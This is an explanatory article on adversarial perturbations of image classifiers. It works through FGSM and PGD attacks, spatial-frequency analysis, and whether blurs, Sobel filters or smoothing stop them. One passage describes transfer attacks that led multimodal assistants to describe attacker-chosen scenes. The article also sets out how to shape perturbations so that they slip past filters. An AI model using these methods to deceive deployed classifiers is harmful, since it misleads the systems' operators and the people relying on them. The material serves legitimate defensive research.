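# Pre-processing filters against adversarial perturbations: Sobel filtering and randomized smoothing

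## What is an adversarial perturbation, and where would a filter stop it?

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the input of a machine-learning classifier, chosen to make the classifier give a wrong answer. Most of the research concerns images. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes an early demonstration in which the values of a photograph were changed by about the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record. The two pictures look the same to a person, but GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network of the time, assigned the changed one to a different class. The US standards institute NIST (2025) classes such attacks as evasion because they target a finished model in use, unlike poisoning attacks, which corrupt its training.

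Some defences treat the perturbation as a kind of noise and act when the classifier runs. A fixed filter transforms the image once before the classifier receives it. The Sobel operator, for example, marks the places where brightness changes sharply. Randomized smoothing classifies many copies of the image, each with different random noise added, and returns the most frequent answer.

### Images, classifiers and perturbations

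To a computer, an image is a list of numbers. A greyscale picture has one brightness value per pixel, and a colour picture has three, for red, green and blue. In ordinary image files, these values are whole numbers from 0 to 255. Many papers divide them by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1, so a change of 8 in one paper is a change of about 0.031 in another. Each picture in CIFAR-10, a standard test collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, is 32 by 32 pixels, or 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers.

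A classifier is a function f that takes that list, computes a score for every class, and returns the class with the highest score. Given an image x that the classifier labels correctly, the attacker looks for a perturbation δ, a second list of the same length, that makes the classifier label x + δ wrongly. The attack is targeted if the attacker wants a particular wrong class and untargeted if any wrong class will do.

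Without a limit on the size of δ, the attacker could replace the picture with a different one. Two common measures of size are the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest absolute change to any single value, and the ℓ2 norm, or Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If four grey pixels all have the value 100, the perturbation (4, −4, 4, −4) changes them to 104, 96, 104 and 96. Its ℓ∞ norm is 4 and its ℓ2 norm is √(16 + 16 + 16 + 16) = 8. The perturbation (8, 0, 0, 0) has the same ℓ2 norm, but its ℓ∞ norm is 8 because the whole change is in one pixel.

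For a full image, the two norms can give very different values. A change of 8 to every value of a CIFAR-10 picture has an ℓ∞ norm of 8 and an ℓ2 norm of 8 × √3,072, or about 443 (1.74 if pixel values run from 0 to 1). A result "at size 0.5" therefore means little without the norm and the scale.

### How an attacker computes the perturbation

Suppose the classifier's score is a weighted sum of the pixel values. If no pixel may move by more than ε, the attacker raises the score most by moving every pixel by the full ε, up where its weight is positive and down where its weight is negative. With weights (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5) and ε = 4, the perturbation (4, −4, 4, −4) raises the score by 8. With 3,072 values and weights of the same magnitude, the score would rise by 6,144, although no pixel would move by more than 4. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks, which are not linear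 overall, behave linearly enough for these tiny changes to add up and mislead them.

Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) carries the idea over to networks. It uses the loss J(θ, x, y), which measures the error of a network with parameters θ on an image x whose correct class is y. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image, written ∇ₓJ, gives for each pixel value the rate at which the error grows as that value increases. FGSM keeps only the signs:

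x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

FGSM takes a single gradient computation. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, FGSM with ε = 0.25 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1 made one network misclassify 89.4% of the perturbed digits.

One large step relies on the gradient at the original image, and the gradient changes as the image moves. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, took many small steps instead and recomputed the gradient at each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, began from a random point near the image and studied the procedure under its name from optimization theory, projected gradient descent (PGD):

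x_(t+1) = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x_t, y)) )

α is the size of one step, and the projection Π pulls any value that has moved further than ε from the original back to that limit. With ε = 8 and α = 2, a pixel that starts at 100 and is pushed up at every step reaches 108 after four steps and stays there. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. They conjectured that no other attack based on gradients alone would do much better. PGD is still the standard benchmark for defences, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025).

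FGSM and PGD both need the gradient, and computing it requires the model's parameters. An attack that uses the target model's parameters is a white-box attack. An attacker without them can compute the perturbation on a substitute model and try it on the target, which is a transfer attack. Transfer attacks often succeed because models with different designs and training data tend to misclassify the same perturbed images.

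Recent commercial systems are also vulnerable to transfer attacks. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) computed perturbations on openly available models and tried them on GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which take images and answer in text. They did not query these targets while preparing the images. In the most successful case, 93% of the attacks made the target describe a scene the attacker chose instead of the real one.

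### Three kinds of accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked test images that a system classifies correctly with its defence switched on. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack. Robust accuracy depends heavily on the choice of attack, as Mądry and colleagues found with a CIFAR-10 network. They had trained the network to resist perturbations with an ℓ∞ norm of up to 8 on the scale from 0 to 255, and they attacked it with perturbations of the same size.

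| Attack | Model used to compute it | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.3% |
| FGSM | The network itself | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | The network itself | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | The network itself | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps | A separately trained copy | 64.2% |
| PGD, 7 steps | A copy trained on ordinary images only | 86.0% |

Twenty steps of PGD on the network itself cut its accuracy almost in half, but a tester who tried only perturbations from the ordinary copy would conclude that the network is nearly immune. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, since a better attack could lower it.

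Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the system classifies correctly and for which there is a proof that no perturbation up to a stated size changes the answer. It is a lower bound on accuracy under the worst possible attack of that size. An image's certified radius is the size up to which its proof holds. Suppose that at some size, 60 of 100 test images are correctly classified and have proofs, and 70 of the 100 are still correctly classified under PGD. Accuracy under the worst possible attack of that size is then between 60% and 70%.

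### What a linear filter does to pixels

A linear filter replaces each pixel with a weighted sum of that pixel and its neighbours. The weights sit in a small grid, the kernel, which slides over the image one pixel at a time. The name of this operation is convolution. (Strictly, convolution flips the kernel first, which makes no difference when the kernel is symmetric.) The simplest blur has a 3×3 kernel with 1/9 in every cell, so that each new value is the plain average of nine old ones. Take a flat grey area with one bright pixel in it:

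```
100  100  100
100  190  100
100  100  100
```

The new value at the centre is (8 × 100 + 190) / 9 = 110, so the spike shrinks from 90 to 10. Each of the eight neighbours also rises to 110, because the bright pixel lies within its window.

Since the filter F only multiplies and adds, its effect on a perturbed image splits into two parts:

F(x + δ) = F(x) + F(δ)

The classifier receives the blurred image plus the blurred perturbation, and how much of the perturbation survives depends on its pattern. Suppose the attacker adds 9 to some pixels and subtracts 9 from others, alternating like the squares of a chessboard. A 3×3 window centred on a raised pixel holds five raised pixels and four lowered ones, so the average change is (5 × 9 − 4 × 9)/9 = 1. If the attacker instead raises every pixel in the area by 9, the average also rises by 9, and the blur removes none of the perturbation.

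The same averaging also blurs the picture's edges. Where brightness jumps from 100 to 200 across a vertical edge, the blurred row is 100, 133, 167, 200. The single jump becomes three smaller steps, and a classifier that depends on fine detail loses some of it. Kernels that mix positive and negative weights, such as the Sobel kernels, respond to the differences between neighbouring pixels instead of averaging them away.

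### Before the filter or after it

In a working system the filter is one link in a chain, which Khalid, Hanif and Shafique (2021), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Deep Neural Networks*, lay out as follows:

camera → filter → classifier

An attacker may add the perturbation before or after the filter. If it enters after the filter, the classifier receives F(x) + δ, with δ unchanged. If it enters before the filter, through the scene, the camera or the image file, the classifier receives F(x + δ). The filter can help only in this second case, and for a linear filter the benefit depends on whether F(δ) does less harm than δ. Khalid and colleagues consider this case more realistic because an outsider can rarely access the filter's output but needs only a compromised camera to add a perturbation before the filter.

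In *FAdeML*, Khalid, Hanif and colleagues (2018) compared adding a perturbation before and after the filter, using a network that recognizes German traffic signs. They aimed for five specific errors, such as reading a stop sign as a 60 km/h limit. FGSM and two related attacks produced all five when the perturbation was added after the filter. When it was added before, averaging filters cancelled the errors, although the network's confidence in its answers stayed lower than usual.

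These attacks used the network's parameters but did not account for the filter, so they were white-box attacks on the classifier but filter-unaware. NIST defines a white-box attacker more strictly, as someone with full knowledge of the system, which can include its defences. A filter-aware attack, computed against the filter and classifier together, meets that definition.

A perturbation on a physical object has to survive being photographed before it reaches any filter. Kurakin and colleagues printed perturbed images on an office printer, photographed them with a phone under normal indoor lighting and gave the photographs to the network. A large fraction of the images still fooled it, even though the perturbations had not been designed to withstand printing or photography.

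An attacker can also put the perturbation on the camera lens. *Adversarial camera stickers (2019)* describes a sticker with a pattern of dots that made a network classify a keyboard as a computer mouse from most angles and distances. The optics allow only blurry dots, not the fine pixel-by-pixel patterns of most digital attacks, so an averaging filter would remove little of the perturbation.

### Defending without retraining

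The main alternative to a run-time defence is adversarial training, which changes the classifier itself. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on a loss that gave equal weight to ordinary images and to FGSM versions of them, and its error rate on attacked MNIST digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues stated the goal as two nested problems:

min over θ of the average of [ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

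The attacker's inner problem is to find the allowed perturbation that raises the loss L the most. The outer problem is to choose parameters θ that keep this worst-case loss low. In practice, PGD approximates the inner maximum.

Adversarial training takes much more computation than ordinary training and can lower accuracy on clean images. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues ran seven PGD steps on the training images before each parameter update, so each update took about eight gradient computations instead of one. The network's clean accuracy was 95.2% with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. Some small networks trained against PGD assigned every image to the same class.

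Wesego and Rooshenas (2026) point out in *TARO* that the protection also tends to be specific to the type of perturbation used in training. *NADD* (2026) adds that the extra training time becomes a serious obstacle on large collections such as ImageNet. Both papers work on purification, in which a generative model reconstructs the image at run time before classification, and present it as a way around these problems.

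A run-time defence can leave the model's parameters unchanged, so an operator can put a filter in front of a model that someone else trained, and can adjust or remove it later without retraining the model. Shafique, Naseer and colleagues (2021) observe in *Robust Machine Learning Systems* that most practical systems include some pre-processing of their inputs. Many therefore already have a suitable place for a filter. However, a classifier behind a Sobel filter may need retraining on filtered images, because an image that shows only edges looks very different from the photographs in an ordinary training set.

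A convenient filter can still be a weak defence. According to NIST, researchers have repeatedly published defences after testing them on weak attacks, and stronger attacks have then broken them. NIST names three classes of defence that have proved resilient, and fixed input filters are not among them. The three are adversarial training, randomized smoothing and formal verification, which uses mathematical methods to check a network's behaviour over a whole range of inputs.

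## Does an adversarial perturbation behave like noise?

Photographers use blurs to remove grain from pictures. A fixed filter in front of a classifier extends this practice to attacks, on the premise that an adversarial perturbation is a kind of noise. The premise is plausible. The perturbation is small, it means nothing to a person, and when magnified it often looks like the fine grain of a photograph taken in poor light. Shafique and colleagues call it imperceptible noise and put it into one formula with the ordinary noise of the surroundings:

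f(x) ≠ f(x + δ + EN), with δ no larger than ε

EN stands for environmental noise, which exists even without an attack. The survey lists pre-processing filters as a countermeasure, along with adversarial retraining and gradient masking (hiding the gradients an attacker needs).

In the formula, δ and EN are both numbers added to pixels, but their effects on a classifier can differ by a factor of hundreds.

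### Random and chosen directions

Take again the classifier whose score is a weighted sum of pixel values, now with d weights w = (w₁, …, w_d). The attacker's best perturbation, ε · sign(w), raises the score by

ε · (|w₁| + … + |w_d|) = ε‖w‖₁

where ‖w‖₁, the ℓ1 norm, is the sum of the absolute weights. Now let a coin toss decide the sign of each change. Some changes raise the score, others lower it, and most of the effect cancels. The average shift is zero, and its typical size (the standard deviation) is

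ε · √(w₁² + … + w_d²) = ε‖w‖₂

In the earlier example with four weights, coin tosses typically shift the score by 4, while the attacker shifts it by 8. With 3,072 weights, coin tosses typically shift it by about 111, while the attacker shifts it by 6,144.

If the weights come from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation s, their average absolute value is about 0.8s. Then ‖w‖₁ is about 0.8sd and ‖w‖₂ is about s√d, so the attacker's advantage is about 0.8√d. A colour image of 224×224 pixels has d = 150,528 values, so the advantage is about 310. The two perturbations have the same ℓ∞ norm, ε, and the same ℓ2 norm, ε√d, so the difference in their effect comes from their direction.

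Reducing a perturbation's energy (the sum of its squared changes) therefore does not necessarily make it harmless. Suppose that a 3×3 average blurs the attacker's perturbation and that the weights of neighbouring pixels are independent. Of the nine values averaged in each window, only the centre one is sure to match the sign of the centre pixel's weight. The other eight raise the score about as often as they lower it. The blurred perturbation still shifts the score by about ε‖w‖₁/9, which for the 224×224 image is 34 times the typical shift from unfiltered random noise. If neighbouring weights tend to share a sign, the blur removes less of the attacker's shift.

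In *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026) analysed an idealized filter that leaves clean images unchanged and shrinks every deviation from them. The decision boundary is the surface in the space of images where the classifier's answer changes. If it passes very close to the clean image, even the shrunken perturbation can cross it, so the attack can still succeed.

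The same scaling appears in neural networks, although they are not linear. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved that if the decision boundary is flat enough, a perturbation in a random direction must be roughly √d times as long as the shortest adversarial one to change the classification. For their ImageNet networks, √d is about 400.

They also considered an attacker who can use only m of the d dimensions, selected at random, but can choose freely within them. The perturbation must then be √(d/m) times as long, so an attacker limited to 1% of the dimensions needs one only ten times as long. Measurements on four networks came within about 10% of this prediction on average. A filter that blocked 99 directions in every 100 could therefore still let an attack through, although the directions that a real filter leaves open are not random. In one demonstration,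 the perturbation consisted entirely of faint copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", and the network classified the result as a pineapple.

The figure of 310 is still only an illustration. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that networks behave less linearly along the FGSM direction than along random ones, which contradicts the assumption behind the linear explanation.

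Training on noise also does little to prepare a network for an attack. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one network on digits with either +ε or −ε added at random to each pixel, and it still misclassified 86.2% of digits perturbed by FGSM, compared with 89.4% for the ordinary network. A network trained with noise drawn uniformly from between −ε and ε misclassified 90.4%. Adversarial training reduced the error rate to 17.9%.

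Noise and adversarial perturbations are nevertheless related. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, showed that a classifier's error rate in random noise predicts how near the closest adversarial perturbation lies. For a linear classifier that errs on a fraction μ of noisy copies of an image, the ℓ2 distance to the nearest error is

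distance = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

where σ is the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. If σ = 0.1 and μ = 1%, the distance is 0.23. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 picture lies 0.1 × √3,072 = 5.54 away, more than 20 times as far.

Most of the neural networks' results lay close to this line. One ImageNet network classified 0.1% of the noisy copies of a photograph as a miniature poodle. The formula gives a distance of 0.246 from the photograph to the nearest such error, and PGD found one at 0.189. The noisy copies were about 31 away. An attack that could target any wrong class found an error at 0.024.

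Ford and colleagues conclude that errors on noisy inputs and adversarial errors are manifestations of the same phenomenon. This is a good reason to make classifiers more accurate on noisy inputs, which moves the decision boundary farther from the inputs. It is a much weaker reason to use a filter to remove the perturbation, because the attacker has picked the one direction in which even a tiny remainder may cause an error.

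### Spatial frequency

The standard way to describe the patterns that a blur removes or spares is spatial frequency. Any image is a sum of waves, each a regular pattern of light and dark stripes with its own spacing, direction and strength. Low frequencies are broad, gradual changes, such as the shading of a sky. High frequencies are fine detail, up to a pattern that alternates at every pixel. The Fourier transform computes the strength of each wave. For a greyscale image x of M×N pixels, the wave with u cycles along one side and v along the other has the coefficient

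F(u, v) = Σₘ Σₙ x(m, n) · e^(−2πi(um/M + vn/N))

and its strength is the absolute value of F(u, v). Several of the studies below use the discrete cosine transform (DCT), a close relative built from cosine waves.

A blur weakens high frequencies more than low ones. The 3×3 average multiplies the contrast of vertical stripes that repeat every p pixels by (1 + 2cos(360°/p))/3. Stripes that repeat every three pixels disappear, those that repeat every four keep a third of their contrast, and those that repeat every 16 keep 95%. Photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies, so if perturbations consisted only of high frequencies, a blur could remove them with little damage to the picture.

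### Where ordinary perturbations lie

In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) ran PGD on every test image and averaged the spectra of the perturbations that succeeded. Against an ordinary network, the perturbations were about equally strong at all frequencies. They were therefore higher-frequency than photographs, but a blur would leave their low-frequency part in place. Against an adversarially trained network, the perturbations were mostly low-frequency, much like photographs.

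Yin and colleagues then added single waves to test images, without using gradients. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network was highly sensitive to waves of all but the lowest frequencies. On ImageNet, some waves with an ℓ2 norm of 15.7 (with pixel values from 0 to 1) cut accuracy to below 30%. They concluded that an attacker could easily find errors by searching low frequencies, so one should not expect removing high frequencies to protect against a worst-case attack.

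The answer also depends on the dataset. *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2021) measured how strongly a network's output responds to each DCT frequency of a PGD perturbation. The response was strongest at high frequencies for CIFAR-10, but at low to middle frequencies for ImageNet and its reduced version TinyImageNet, even without adversarial training. The pattern was the same with a second network design and with ℓ2 attacks.

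In another experiment, they trained networks on images from which they had randomly deleted 90% of the components in the lowest quarter of frequencies. Accuracy fell by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on TinyImageNet and 35% on ImageNet. Heavy deletion in the highest quarter had almost no effect on accuracy on TinyImageNet or ImageNet.

A blur can therefore look promising on CIFAR-10 but remove little of what makes an attack work on larger photographs. Maiya and colleagues think this is why people came to believe that perturbations are high-frequency, because most early experiments with blurs and JPEG compression used CIFAR-10. They add that the reasoning lacks a control, because nobody can fairly test the opposite filter, which removes much of the information about the correct class along with the low frequencies.

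Later work mostly supports the idea that the frequencies a network is sensitive to depend on its training data. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) describes CIFAR-10 networks as sensitive to both low and high frequencies, and Tiny ImageNet networks as much more sensitive to low ones. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports that an ordinary ImageNet network relies less on high frequencies than its CIFAR-10 counterpart. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) found in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* that the training method and the network's design also matter.

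One recent result seems to point the other way. In *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) computed PGD perturbations with ε = 4/255 for eleven ImageNet models and found that the perturbations' power rose towards high frequencies in every model. The way they added up power may explain part of the difference. They summed the power of all waves of the same frequency, whatever their direction. An image contains many more high-frequency waves than low-frequency ones, so even a perturbation with equal power in every wave would give a rising curve.

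### What happens without the high frequencies

A direct test is to remove the high frequencies from attacked images and see whether the classifier recovers. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) did this on CIFAR-10 in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, using a filter that removes every frequency above a cutoff. They used PGD with ε = 8/255 to attack several convolutional networks, which are built from layers of small learned filters. With a very low cutoff, the networks did equally badly on attacked and clean images because both were too blurred. As the cutoff rose, accuracy on the attacked images climbed to about 40% and then fell to 0%.

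When the attack was designed without accounting for the filter, the best cutoff restored the correct classification for a substantial share of the images, but fewer than half. For vision transformers, a newer design that processes an image as a set of patches, accuracy began to fall at low and middle frequencies, so blurring helps them less.

Shao and colleagues tried changing the networks instead of the images. They replaced 30% or 50% of the training pictures with versions that left only a chosen frequency band intact. Steering networks towards low frequencies greatly changed how much they relied on different frequencies, but made them only modestly more robust. Steering them towards the middle band that people use to recognize objects did not improve robustness and sometimes reduced it.

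### Attacks confined to low frequencies

An attacker can choose which frequencies to perturb instead of accepting the spectrum that PGD produces. *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (2018) reports that searching only low frequencies consistently finds perturbations almost as small as the best available.

Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, tested low-frequency perturbations on the four best defences from a 2017 competition. Each placed a preprocessor in front of an adversarially trained ImageNet network. The four preprocessors were a trained denoiser, random resizing and padding, a set of geometric changes such as rotation and zoom, and a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood. The researchers computed the perturbations on 1,000 images with a variant of PGD, keeping only the lowest 128×128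 of the 299×299 DCT components, or 18.3%.

The four preprocessors added almost no protection against the low-frequency perturbations, even though these were computed on the network without its preprocessor. The attack succeeded as often against the winning denoiser as against the bare network. Perturbations limited to middle, high or randomly selected frequencies did worse, so the advantage came from the low frequencies and not from the smaller search space. Restricting perturbations to low frequencies brought no benefit against an ordinary, undefended network.

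These perturbations were visible at the competition's limit of ε = 16/255, though people could still recognize the pictures. Maiya and colleagues describe low-frequency perturbations as imperceptible at ε = 4/255 on ImageNet.

The results on CIFAR-10 were again different. Sharma and colleagues attacked Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network with ε = 8/255 and kept fewer and fewer of the perturbation's frequencies. The network misclassified 12.9% of images without an attack.

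| DCT components kept | Share of all components | Attack success, computed on the network itself | Attack success, computed on an adversarially trained copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32×32 | 100% | 54.6% | 38.1% |
| 24×24 | 56% | 48.1% | 33.1% |
| 16×16 | 25% | 46.4% | 28.8% |
| 8×8 | 6% | 37.0% | 25.4% |
| 4×4 | 2% | 26.5% | 20.0% |

Every restriction made the attack weaker, so a blur that forced an attacker into the low frequencies would give some protection here. The protection would be small at first, because an attacker limited to a quarter of the components lost only about eight percentage points.

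Evidence is mixed on which frequencies matter in attacks on models that combine images and text. In *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026), PGD with ε = 8/255 succeeded on 79% of 400 samples when limited to low frequencies and on 82% when limited to high ones. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) reports that low-frequency attacks on CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, are inefficient and that perturbations depend on middle and high frequencies. Blurring weakens high frequencies, so it could plausibly help CLIP more than the models in the first study.

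The attack method can also determine the perturbation's spectrum. In *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026), the attacker builds the perturbation with the decoder of a generative model instead of altering pixels directly, and nearly all of its energy falls close to zero frequency, where a blur has the least effect. Physical attacks can also be hard to filter out. In *BlurNet*, Raju and Lipasti (2019) compared the spectrum of a stop sign with that of the same sign carrying adversarial stickers. They saw no significant difference and judged input filtering a questionable defence against stickers.

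## What does a Sobel filter do to an image and to a perturbation?

The Sobel operator turns a picture into an edge map, in which flat areas are black and sharp changes in brightness appear as bright lines. Graduate students Irwin Sobel and Gary Feldman presented it in a 1968 talk at the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Project. 彭 (2014), in *作者40年后谈Sobel算子的由来和定义*, reprints Sobel's account of its origin. Sobel never published the operator, and it became known through colleagues' work and a footnote in a 1973 textbook.

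Sobel wanted an estimate of the brightness gradient (how steeply brightness rises at a pixel, and in which direction) that took little computation. The usual method at the time, the Roberts cross, used a 2×2 block of pixels, and its response depended too much on the direction of the edge. Sobel used a 3×3 block, in which the centre pixel's eight neighbours form four opposite pairs. He treated the brightness difference within each pair as an arrow along the line joining the two pixels, divided it by the distance between them, and added the four arrows. Diagonal neighbours are √2 times as far apart, and only 1/√2 of a diagonal arrow points sideways, so a diagonal pair contributes half as much to the horizontal gradient as the horizontal pair does, which gives the operator its weights of 1 and 2.

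### The two kernels

The operator uses two kernels, one for changes from left to right and one for changes from top to bottom:

```
       −1   0   1              −1  −2  −1
Kx  =  −2   0   2       Ky  =   0   0   0
       −1   0   1               1   2   1
```

If Gx and Gy are the results of sliding these kernels over the image, the strength of the edge at each pixel is the gradient magnitude:

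G = √(Gx² + Gy²)

Some textbooks print the kernels with opposite signs, which makes no difference to G.

Suppose every row of an image has the pixel values 100, 100, 200, 200. At the last pixel before the jump, Kx gives (200 + 2 × 200 + 200) − (100 + 2 × 100 + 100) = 400. It also gives 400 at the first pixel after the jump, and Gy is zero throughout. An edge of height h becomes a line two pixels wide with a value of 4h. The University of Washington's *The Sobel operator* notes that the standard definition leaves out a factor of 1/8, which would give the true gradient (here 50 per pixel) but does not matter for finding edges.

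A diagonal edge of the same height gives about 4.24h, only 6% more than the vertical edge. If the filter used plain differences between left and right neighbours and between top and bottom neighbours, the diagonal edge would give 41% more.

An edge map contains much less information than the original image. The weights in each kernel add up to zero, so adding the same amount to every pixel doesn't change the edge map, whereas a blur preserves that brightness shift. The MIT textbook chapter *Image Derivatives* shows that simple differences between neighbouring pixels are enough to rebuild a signal except for its average value. The gradient magnitude also discards the sign and direction of each change, so a dark shape on a light background and a light shape on a dark one give the same map.

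### Smoothing along the edge, differencing across it

Each Sobel kernel is the product of two short ones. Kx is the column (1, 2, 1) multiplied by the row (−1, 0, 1):

```
1
2   ×   −1   0   1
1
```

The row subtracts the left neighbour from the right one. The column averages these differences over three adjacent rows, giving the middle row double weight. For a vertical edge, the filter therefore takes differences across the edge and smooths along it.

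A wave shows how strongly the filter responds to each spatial frequency. Let ωx = 360°/p for stripes that repeat every p pixels from left to right, and define ωy in the same way from top to bottom. At pixel m, the differencing part turns a wave cos(ωx·m) into

cos(ωx(m + 1)) − cos(ωx(m − 1)) = −2 sin ωx · sin(ωx·m)

This is the same wave, shifted by a quarter of its period and multiplied by 2 sin ωx. At pixel n, the smoothing part gives

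cos(ωy(n − 1)) + 2cos(ωy·n) + cos(ωy(n + 1)) = (2 + 2cos ωy) · cos(ωy·n)

Because the kernel is a product, the two factors multiply:

|response of Kx| = |2 sin ωx · (2 + 2cos ωy)|

MIT gives half this value because its differencing kernel is half as large.

A 3×3 Gaussian blur applies the same (1, 2, 1) smoothing in both directions and divides the result by 16:

```
1/16  ×   1   2   1
          2   4   2
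          1   2   1
```

The table below compares the two filters on vertical stripes. An edge of height h gives a Sobel response of 4h, so the figures in the Sobel column are not the stripes' gain relative to the rest of the picture.

| Stripes repeat every | Sobel multiplies their amplitude by | Gaussian blur multiplies it by |
|---|---|---|
| 2 pixels | 0 | 0 |
| 3 pixels | 6.9 | 0.25 |
| 4 pixels | 8.0 | 0.50 |
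| 8 pixels | 5.7 | 0.85 |
| 16 pixels | 3.1 | 0.96 |
| 32 pixels | 1.6 | 0.99 |
| Never (flat area) | 0 | 1 |

The Sobel operator is more accurately called a band-pass filter than a high-pass one, and MIT credits this property for the operator's tolerance of noise. It removes flat areas and weakens slow changes, which is why people often call it high-pass, but it also removes the finest detail. Even the differencing kernel (−1, 0, 1) smooths a little, because it has the same effect as averaging neighbouring pixels and then taking differences. It therefore gives zero for a row that alternates between +1 and −1.

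The Sobel filter therefore smooths an image in the sense that it suppresses the finest detail, but it does not return a cleaner version of the picture, as a blur is meant to.

### Random noise

Suppose each pixel contains independent random noise with standard deviation σ. A linear filter multiplies σ by the square root of the sum of the filter's squared weights. For the plain difference (−1, 0, 1), this gives √2 · σ, or 1.41σ. The Sobel kernel gives √12 · σ, or 3.46σ, but it also turns an edge of height 1 into a response of 4, so the noise relative to that edge is 3.46σ/4 = 0.87σ.

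Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, scaled four edge filters to respond equally to a step edge, then measured the noise from each on a flat area. The Prewitt filter replaces the Sobel weights 1, 2, 1 with 1, 1, 1, and the Scharr filter uses 3, 10, 3.

| Filter | Calculated noise relative to a unit step | Birchfield's measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Plain difference | 1.41σ | 20.93 |
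| Scharr | 0.96σ | 14.32 |
| Sobel | 0.87σ | 12.97 |
| Prewitt | 0.82σ | 12.29 |

Noise with a standard deviation of 15 grey levels would produce all four measurements to within 1.5%. Prewitt does slightly better than Sobel because equal weights average out independent noise most effectively. But Sobel's response depends less on the direction of the edge, as an online guide from the University of Edinburgh also notes.

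In the unfiltered image, the noise relative to a unit step is σ. The Gaussian blur keeps the brightness on either side of an edge and lowers the noise to 0.375σ, so the ratio falls by 62%. The Sobel filter lowers the ratio by 13%, so the blur is much better for removing random noise.

In a flat area, noise in Gx and Gy averages out to zero, but noise in the gradient magnitude G does not, because G is never negative. With Gaussian noise, the average G there is 4.34σ. If σ is 8, that is about 35, the same as the response to a real edge almost 9 grey levels high.

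### Checkerboards and stripes

An attacker can choose the pattern of the perturbation. Under a limit of ε = 8/255, the attacker can change each pixel by up to 8 grey levels. If the attacker adds 8 and subtracts 8 in a chessboard pattern over a flat area of the picture, the pixels to the left and right of any pixel have the same value, as do those above and below. The differences that the Sobel filter computes are then all zero, so it erases the perturbation completely, as does the 3×3 Gaussian blur.

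Now let the attacker use vertical stripes, two pixels brighter and two pixels darker, so that the pattern repeats every four pixels:

```
Perturbation          +8    +8    −8    −8    +8    +8
After Gaussian blur   +4    +4    −4    −4    +4    +4
Sobel, Gx            +64   −64   −64   +64   +64   −64
Sobel, G              64    64    64    64    64    64
```

The blur halves the amplitude of the stripes. The Sobel filter gives a response of 8ε, or 64, at every pixel, the same as it gives for a real edge of height 16. No perturbation of at most ε per pixel can produce a larger Gx, because the absolute weights of Kx add up to 8. Random noise with a standard deviation of 8 has the same typical size per pixel but gives an average G of 35.

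How a system stores the edge map affects how large the stripes are in the classifier's input. According to the University of Edinburgh guide, many Sobel responses exceed the maximum of 255 and are cut off. This cut-off makes all edges more than 64 grey levels high equally bright. The stripes reach a quarter of the full range, although the attacker changed each pixel by only 3% of it. Dividing the map by 4 reduces the stripes to 16 but weakens the real edges by the same factor.

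Stripes are a realistic threat because an existing attack starts with them. The attack in *Square Attack* (2019) uses only the scores a model returns, not its gradients. Its starting stripes are vertical and one pixel wide, each randomly brighter or darker by ε in each colour channel, and were chosen because convolutional networks are particularly sensitive to them. Against a VGG-16 network with ε = 0.05, the median number of queries was one, so the starting stripes were enough for at least half of the images.

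That network had no filter in front of it, but we can calculate the effect of a Sobel filter on one channel. Gx has magnitude 8ε where the stripes on either side of a pixel have opposite signs, which happens half the time, and is zero elsewhere. The attack in *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (2025) also uses these stripes.

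Other attack patterns are closer to the checkerboard. In *Almost for Free*, Warnecke and Rieck (2026) trained a 3×3 kernel whose output misleads a network when added to the image. One kernel for ResNet-50 multiplies a checkerboard pattern by about 6 and a flat area by only 0.1. A Sobel filter would erase the checkerboard part of such a perturbation, but photographs contain little detail that fine, so much of the perturbation could lie at frequencies the filter passes.

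Warnecke and Rieck also used the Sobel filter as an attack, by subtracting a scaled copy of an image's edge map from the image. With typical changes of about 25 grey levels, this changed a VGG-13 network's prediction for 27% of images. Random noise of equal strength changed even more of that network's predictions, so the result is weak evidence that the edges mattered. A kernel trained on only 100 images changed the prediction for 56% of images.

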